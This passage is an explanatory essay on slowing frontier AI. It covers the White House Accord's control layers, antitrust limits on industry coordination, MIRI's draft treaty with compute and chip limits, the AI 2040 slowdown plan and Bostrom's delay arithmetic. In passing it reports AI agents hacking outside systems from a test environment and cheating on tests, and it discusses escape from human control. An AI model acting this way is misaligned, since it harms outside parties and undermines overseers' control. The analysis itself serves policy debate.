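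A combination of the three measures would be harder to game, but the companies would have to decide how to combine them. If exceeding any one limit is enough to stop a company, a single badly designed test could halt it for no good reason. If a company has to stop only when it exceeds all three, it can carry on by keeping one score low. Nobody has yet proposed a formula that both companies accept.

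### The White House Accord

The agreement that companies actually signed avoids this problem by not limiting capability. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to the deadlines in the table, which come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

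| Layer | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
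| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

These layers could do some good. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger. Under the accord, an internal safety team would also report to board members, so executives could no longer keep a warning from them, though the board members would still have to act on it.

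The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although it leaves open that laws might make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The December deadlines cover when companies must hire an auditor, but not when the auditor has to finish. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Sacks said it showed that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

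None of the four layers limits a model's capabilities, a company's compute or the pace of development, and none forbids recursive self-improvement. A company could satisfy all four and immediately start training a model ten times as large. The controls might delay a particular model if an auditor found a fault and the board insisted on repairing it, but a company without known faults could go as fast as it liked.

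The accord also covers only six companies, which don't include Amazon or any Chinese developer. Each company sets its own standards for now, so an auditor might approve something at one company that another forbids. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which is similar to the democratic coordination in Amodei's plan. If they discussed how fast to advance at those meetings, they could get into legal trouble.

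### The antitrust problem

A company may delay its own product for any reason, but if competitors agree to delay theirs, customers have to wait and can't buy from a rival instead. American antitrust law exists to prevent that kind of harm, and companies can't be sure that a court would accept safety as a justification. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

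Antitrust law also makes it harder to build trust. A conditional pledge would help five willing companies slow down because it takes effect only when four have signed, but it is plainly an agreement among competitors and so carries legal risk. A company can avoid that risk by announcing its own plans unconditionally, but its rivals then learn less about whether it will stick to those plans if they don't follow.

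Even public statements carry some risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. This is only an allegation, and it isn't obvious that four people who praised an essay agreed to do anything. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against saying anything more definite.

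Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust exemption could let the largest companies discuss prices or shut out newcomers while claiming to discuss safety, which is the danger Sacks had in mind. Regulators can avoid this by instead issuing guidance on which kinds of cooperation they wouldn't challenge, but guidance doesn't stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did. It may be enough for companies that want to share safety research or incident reports, but an agreement to hold back their best products probably needs stronger protection.

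Companies can also influence each other without agreeing on anything. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top". When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

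This is his own account of his company's influence, but soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI did too. Competition for staff seems most likely to spread practices that cost little. A company that slows down loses customers and revenue to faster rivals, who can use that revenue to pay higher salaries.

### What the companies have done so far

OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security reviews, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them safer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work and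 that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

How much a six-week delay matters depends on the rival. It is less than a fifth of an eight-month lead over Chinese companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in November, so if OpenAI continues at full speed, the delay could put Anthropic six weeks behind. A company that only wanted to look responsible would probably have chosen a step that risked less.

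These actions partly meet Sacks's challenge, since neither company waited for a law. But they are hard to judge, because a developer can describe any late model as a deliberate delay, and only people inside the company know when it originally planned to start training. Embedded evaluators could check that schedule, but OpenAI's November essays don't name any outsider who could confirm its pause or measure its perplexity.

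A pause that one company takes for its own reasons also isn't an agreement. Each company decided how long to wait and can change its mind without breaking a promise. Neither the accord nor OpenAI's proposal includes a penalty. Without one, every company in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to race, even if its leader was sincere in September.

Amodei doesn't think promises are enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that his November essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

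Under a law like this, a cautious company wouldn't lose customers to an American rival that skipped the same precautions. The antitrust risk would also be much smaller, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. An established company might still prefer rules that it can afford and newcomers can't, so Congress would have to check the details for the kind of advantage Sacks suspects.

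Republicans have mostly followed Trump in resisting new rules for AI developers. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation. Trump has told the companies to police themselves, so Democrats would still need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

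## How would an international halt or slowdown work?

An American law could slow American companies, but developers elsewhere would carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers therefore drafted an agreement meant to stop developers everywhere.

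They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. They call its numbers best guesses and accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. The version that Scher and colleagues published at a conference in July 2026 has the same main limits.

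### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. An Executive Council, initially just these two, would set policy and could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as tracking chips. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

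*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority could decide most questions. The newer version puts the two leading AI powers in charge, which may make the treaty more acceptable to them. But either power can block almost anything, including a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

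### Limits on training

The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. It sets three limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion) | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it modifies a model that has already had its initial training | Banned |
| Above 10²² FLOP, but below the bans | Needs approval and monitoring |

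A developer needs permission only for runs above 10²² FLOP. Before such a run, it must show its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. In the earlier version, a developer could go ahead if the international agency hadn't replied within 30 days.

The 10²³ limit also covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't take them back, but governments could stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve the models.

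These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. MIRI's *Summary* reports that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The ban would therefore start at less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expect algorithms to improve before an agreement takes effect. The technical body could exempt things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

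### Registering the chips

To enforce limits on training, governments need to know where the chips are. The draft counts them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility.

Suppose someone hides 16 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 6.4 × 10¹⁵, so reaching 10²⁴ takes

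10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume that less precise arithmetic would let each chip work about two and a half times as fast, which cuts this to two years. Larger clusters would need much less time, so their timetable starts with those. The table uses their assumptions:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering such clusters |
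|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline comes at about the time a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run, except for the very largest data centres, which are hard to hide anyway. The draft itself is stricter, and perhaps unrealistic, since it gives countries only 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit.

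Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners could keep running existing AI models, but would have to switch their chips off if inspectors couldn't confirm what the chips were doing. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the council could limit how many the world makes each year.

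### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit on compute restricts how much arithmetic a developer can do, but better algorithms achieve more with the same arithmetic. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would be as good as a run today with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as much compute, or 2.16 × 10²⁶ operations.

Small runs would benefit equally. After those three years, a run of just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, would achieve what takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, twice the level at which the ban starts. Scher and colleagues use a slower historical estimate, in which the compute needed for a given level of AI falls threefold each year. At that rate, runs that need no permission would match what a run at the ban threshold achieves today after a little over four years, compared with about two and a half at the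 sixfold rate.

The technical body could lower the limits to compensate. But after three years of sixfold annual progress, the ban would have to start at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the 16-chip limit would have to fall to less than a tenth of a chip. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so ordinary home computers would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor such computers and think it would be wrong to try.

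The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. The technical body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer couldn't openly use a forbidden discovery in a large run.

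The authors concede that this might not be enough. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. Another such advance might come without warning, and a different kind of AI might need far fewer chips. New ways of prompting might also make an old model much more capable without any training. The technical body would test new models to measure how much AI was still improving, and propose lowering the limits if necessary.

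The two-country veto is a serious weakness. If the director lowered the limit in an emergency and either the United States or China objected, the limit would go back up after 30 days, even if algorithms had kept improving in the meantime. The limit therefore weakens by default whenever the two countries can't agree.

The draft's tolerance of existing AI is also out of date. Scher and colleagues judged that models available in August 2025 weren't clearly capable of greatly speeding up research towards superintelligence. But Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. An agreement signed now would probably have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues expected controls on use to be more intrusive.

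### Outsiders and rule-breakers

Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell to them. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the authors suggest that members could forbid this too.

A member country accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

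If there was credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions first. They would have to explain any attack publicly and stop it once the threat was gone, and they couldn't use it to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

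Scher and colleagues think governments that understood the danger would use force anyway, and that clear rules would deter violations and make abuse less likely. But a member could attack without permission. The council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so if Russia stayed out and a member bombed a Russian data centre, nothing in the agreement would bar Russia, which has nuclear weapons, from striking back.

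A country could leave the coalition after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

### Ending the halt

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had succeeded for years at solving related problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. The conditions would also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build more advanced AI. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

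The articles contain none of these conditions. They provide for a review conference every three years, but only the council can amend the agreement, so the halt would end when the United States and China both wanted it to. Either could refuse to end it, even after the safety problems were solved, if it thought it would lose the race that followed. Governments might also abandon the halt early if they came to fear a rival's secret project more than building superintelligence themselves.

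### Slowing down until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a plan for a slowdown instead of a halt. The group was known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look*, the new plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. In the plan's illustrative scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*.

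Semafor describes the first step as a temporary pause in frontier research to allow time to build safeguards. Companies in several countries would then slowly develop more capable AI. The plan forbids rapid recursive self-improvement, so that progress "continues at a more historic pace". Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

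MIRI's draft restricts both compute and algorithms. The slowdown plan lets compute grow and is meant to hold back algorithms, so that most progress comes from adding chips. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than ideas, but this approach also makes a surprise discovery more dangerous. If the world had ten times as many chips and somebody found an algorithm ten times as efficient, developers could do 100 times as much as before. In the online discussion of the plan, one participant preferred that governments restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

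The slowdown plan is less clear about who would make decisions. *Total research transparency would be nice* presents openness as the main way to settle the rules, since both countries would see all the AI research. A critical essay, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan explains how governments would see all use of compute but contains no decision procedures. This criticism is fair, because two governments can read the same research and disagree about whether a model is safe. MIRI's draft at least specifies what happens in that case.

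There may also be less time to carry out the plan than it assumed. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that an intelligence explosion, or very rapid recursive self-improvement, now looked likely in 2027. It then proposed pacing AI by reallocating compute.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the bills introduced in the United States and Britain that autumn to fears of powerful systems escaping human control.

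A ban on superintelligence is easy to explain and leaves today's AI legal, but making it take effect in time is difficult. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no regulator can safely test for. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is therefore presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A national ban would need a similar rule about the steps leading up to superintelligence, and it couldn't bind developers abroad.

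The October 2025 statement signed by scientists and celebrities called for a prohibition without working out such rules. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as an example of what it could look like in practice. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | MIRI's draft | Slowdown to 2040 | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is limited** | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research | The speed of progress, especially by automated AI research | Building superintelligence |
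| **Who decides** | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States and China, but the procedure is unclear | National lawmakers, or governments by treaty |
| **What triggers a change** | Both countries agree to change the limits or end the halt | Evidence from published research, with superintelligence expected around 2040 | In the 2025 statement, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
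| **What happens to existing AI** | People can use it but not retrain it heavily | People use it while companies slowly build better models | It stays legal |

### Objections to limiting compute

Compute is a crude measure of danger, since models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability. Scher and colleagues agree and would rather limit capabilities directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the compute in advance.

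Others would wait until AI is closer to being dangerous, because a halt now would deprive people of benefits such as better medicines. Advocates of an immediate halt reply that development must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of it. Waiting would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres.

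Some critics think the draft is too permissive because it leaves the chips intact. This makes the breakout time, how long a country that breaks the agreement needs to gain a dangerous capability, short. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a country could do 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. The authors think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

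The authors kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Twelve days would leave very little time for monitoring and enforcement, since an accused country has five days just to explain itself. They mention a remedy they left out of the draft, installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

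### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it as the only way to stop better algorithms from undermining the limits on compute. They think it could do little harm outside AI. They also think it is practical, because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and probably just a few hundred are essential to frontier AI.

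However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. The authors expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but admit a few researchers with ordinary computers would be harder to find. A ban could also interfere with alignment research, because a training method that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it more capable. The technical body would have to decide whether to allow such a method.

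Critics of the slowdown plan want stricter limits on research than it proposes. One wrote in the online discussion that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. On this view, open research would bring a dangerously efficient algorithm sooner and leave many more companies able to build superintelligence if the agreement collapsed.

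One of the plan's authors replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The author was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to adopt them and could limit the harm. Another participant also saw a problem with secrecy, because if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories and one laboratory discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it and could use it in secret.

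Some people fear that this monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest keeping the inspectors' powers narrow and sharing control of those powers between countries.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the slowdown plan, discusses when governments would need to regulate consumer chips. The worry is that one actor might quietly gather the equivalent of 5% to 10% of the consumer hardware that existed in 2026. If production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, governments could introduce tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't be used to train AI. That would be much less intrusive than inspecting homes, but the margin of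 safety depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If they became six times as efficient each year, 0.02% to 0.05% of that hardware would be enough after three years.

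## Would slowing down lead to a better outcome?

Even if every government kept to a halt or slowdown, it would only give people more time. Whether the world ended up better off would depend on how people used that time and what they lost by waiting longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

### What people could do with the time

Amodei writes that the question about a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from, but today's are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers can, for example, catch an agent cheating on a test, change how they train it, and see whether the next version still cheats.

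Some alignment experiments had to wait, but other preparations didn't. According to *We're Not Ready*, an essay from an earlier round of the debate, good enough information security could take years to build. Companies could have started building it in 2023.

Laws, treaties and inspections also take a long time, even when the models are very good. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He also wants the public to have time to discuss how society should use AI.

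Some safety research can't be finished without more capable models. A method of supervising AI may work on today's systems and fail on one that understands the method better than its supervisors do. If development stopped completely, researchers could keep improving the method but couldn't test it on the more capable systems where it matters most.

AI can speed up some safety work, such as writing and running experiments, searching software for security flaws, and reading records of what agents did. But people still have to decide whether to trust the results, and none of this helps parliaments pass laws faster. So even if AI sped up safety research as much as it sped up other work, institutions would fall further behind.

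### How much time a measure buys

Delaying training can delay dangerous capabilities by a much shorter time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so it will start training later but with better methods.

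Waiting periods seem to work better. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

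Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day waiting period for each generation of Claude is absurdly short. Even if six more generations separated today's models from the ones he fears, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

How much time safety research needs is a matter of judgement. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and in November he still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate with China.

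### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing could save most of them. He asks only what would be best for people who are already alive.

He assumes people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would have 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would lengthen people's lives on average unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. A 3% chance of living 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years, which is still more than 40. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years,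 the highest acceptable risk by this measure would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk fast enough. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ and m₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, from 20% to 18% and so on, r is about 0.105.

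For a starting risk of 20%, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Basic model | Future years count 3% less per year | Same, but life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |

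The waits are short at the top of the table because waiting achieves little, and short at the bottom because research soon makes the system safe enough. A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait in the basic model would be 9.4 years.

Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months and 25% a year for the next year, which would cut it from 20% to about 10%. The best plan in that scenario is to wait those 16 months before launching. Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and then pause before launch, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is nearly the opposite of Lifland's.

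This plan relies on a system being harmless until somebody launches it. OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies from a test environment, so a more capable system might do serious damage while researchers are still studying it.

### A year's delay in numbers

Bostrom's yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is much higher than the real one. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The higher rate gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, even though most people alive today will die decades from now, so it exaggerates how many would die during a short delay.

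Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise saves everyone, so each person has an 80% chance of surviving. If waiting a year would cut the risk to 18%, but 0.75% of people would die in the meantime, each person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would be 99.25% × 82%, or about 81.4%. Waiting would therefore save about 115 million more people on average.

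The result depends on how much safer the extra year makes the launch:

| Risk after a year's delay | Chance of surviving | Average effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 81.4% | 115 million more survivors |
| 19% | 80.4% | 33 million more |
| 19.5% | 79.9% | 9 million fewer |
| 20% | 79.4% | 50 million fewer |

The delay breaks even if it cuts the risk to about 19.4%. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, even a cut to 18% wouldn't quite be enough, which is why his basic model recommends waiting only eight months. Putting 0.75% into his formula instead lengthens the best wait to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter because the death rate would rise as people aged. The 11-year figure also depends on the risk falling by 10% every year for a decade, which is optimistic if researchers solve the easiest problems first.

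The calculation assumes that superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during the delay. If it could have saved only half of them, a cut to 19.7% would be enough. Bostrom also points out that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people, who are more likely to survive the delay.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that calculations like Bostrom's ignore what people want. Most would probably refuse even a small chance of human extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble. Bostrom answered a similar objection by comparing his calculation to a surgeon's estimates, which can inform a patient who still makes the decision. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but no one has asked the world's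 population whether to take the risk.

### Counting future generations

If future generations count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents every later life. Losing the 0.75% of people who die during a year's delay is still terrible, but humanity survives. The main long-term risk of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

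Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching AI against the risk of another catastrophe while waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the chance of another catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. A year's delay would then be worthwhile even if it cut the risk from AI only from 20% to 19.9%. If the risk from AI fell by a tenth each year, it would be worth waiting about 29 years, until that risk was below 1%.

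But a delay that never ended could also do great harm to future generations. Bostrom worries that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, so each new group finds reasons to postpone the launch. If a year's delay cuts the risk from 20% to 18% but has a 3% chance of becoming a permanent ban, the chance of eventually launching superintelligence safely falls from 80% to 79.5%. Someone who thinks humanity can have a good future without superintelligence may accept the delay, but someone who thinks most of the future's value depends on superintelligence would reject it.

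Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether its calculation should leave out future people. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Another replied that people's spending and family size suggest they care mostly about those already alive. Bostrom presents the calculation as one part of a fuller moral view and doesn't claim that only existing people matter.

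### What happens when a pause ends

During a pause, unused chips and research ideas may pile up. This is called an overhang. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, and each year the supply of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. When the ban ends, developers can do the equivalent of 4 × 9 = 36 times as much training as before. They might jump to a much more capable model without building the intermediate ones that would have given researchers and the public time to learn.

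A participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the earlier debate, described a milder version, in which progress only partly catches up after a pause. For example, suppose dangerous AI is four years away, governments halt progress for two years, and progress then resumes a third faster. Dangerous AI arrives after five years instead of four, but researchers have only three years to study improving models. Whether the pause helps depends on how much they can achieve with the old models during the halt.

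Governments that pause training could also restrict chip production and research, as the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would, so that fewer resources build up during the pause. When the pause ended, they could raise the limit on training in small steps to keep developers from using all the accumulated resources at once. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models.

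Given these replies, overhang is a problem to address in designing a pause rather than a reason never to pause. But the replies also make a safe pause more intrusive, and ending it gradually requires an agreement that holds when every developer is most eager to move ahead. A slowdown that never stops training altogether would leave a smaller backlog.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. An exemption for national security could move development into military projects with less public oversight. The powers needed to enforce a long pause could also help a government become more authoritarian.

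### Putting resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that many AI executives and some of their strongest critics focus too much on how fast capabilities improve. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations, which change more slowly, will set the pace of AI's effects. Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

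Their priorities are reforming institutions and making society more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from harm. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so it won't be enough to align the leading companies' models or keep dangerous ones away from people who would misuse them. A resilient power company, for instance, could keep supplying electricity by operating its equipment manually if an attacker disabled its software. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for critical infrastructure in the United States and warn that the adoption of AI is outpacing safeguards.

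A country can build resilience without persuading its rivals, and the work is still useful if a slowdown fails. But resilience helps only with disasters that leave somebody able to recover. Backup generators, for example, wouldn't be much use against a superintelligence that had escaped control and anticipated them.

The weight that danger deserves depends partly on whether AI can soon take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents wrote when attempting open-ended research. This is evidence against full automation today, though the group plans to repeat the test as models improve. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up its own development.

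Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. They object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example. A slowdown could even help their programme if governments used the time to reform institutions, which takes years.

Kapoor and colleagues think that AI may discover drugs faster but that clinical trials would still take years. If trials are what holds up new treatments, delaying AI by a year could delay cures by less than a year and cause fewer deaths than calculated above. They want to make trials faster, which would save lives but also increase the number of deaths caused by delaying AI.

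Slower AI might still bring cures quickly by past standards. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi argues that most signers of the employees' letter want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and only want to prevent progress much faster than that.

### Evidence for and against delay

The most useful evidence would be how much safer a year of work makes AI. If researchers can fix serious faults and show that the fixes hold in more capable models, more time is valuable as long as the remaining risk is high. If the same faults keep returning, or research stalls without newer models to study, the case for delay is weaker. Even then, it might be worth delaying a very dangerous system indefinitely, especially for someone who cares about future generations.

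Evidence that rivals had also slowed down would strengthen the case for delay. The case would be weaker if rivals were training models in secret or stockpiling chips, or if a government spent the extra time on paperwork instead of building the security and institutions it lacked.

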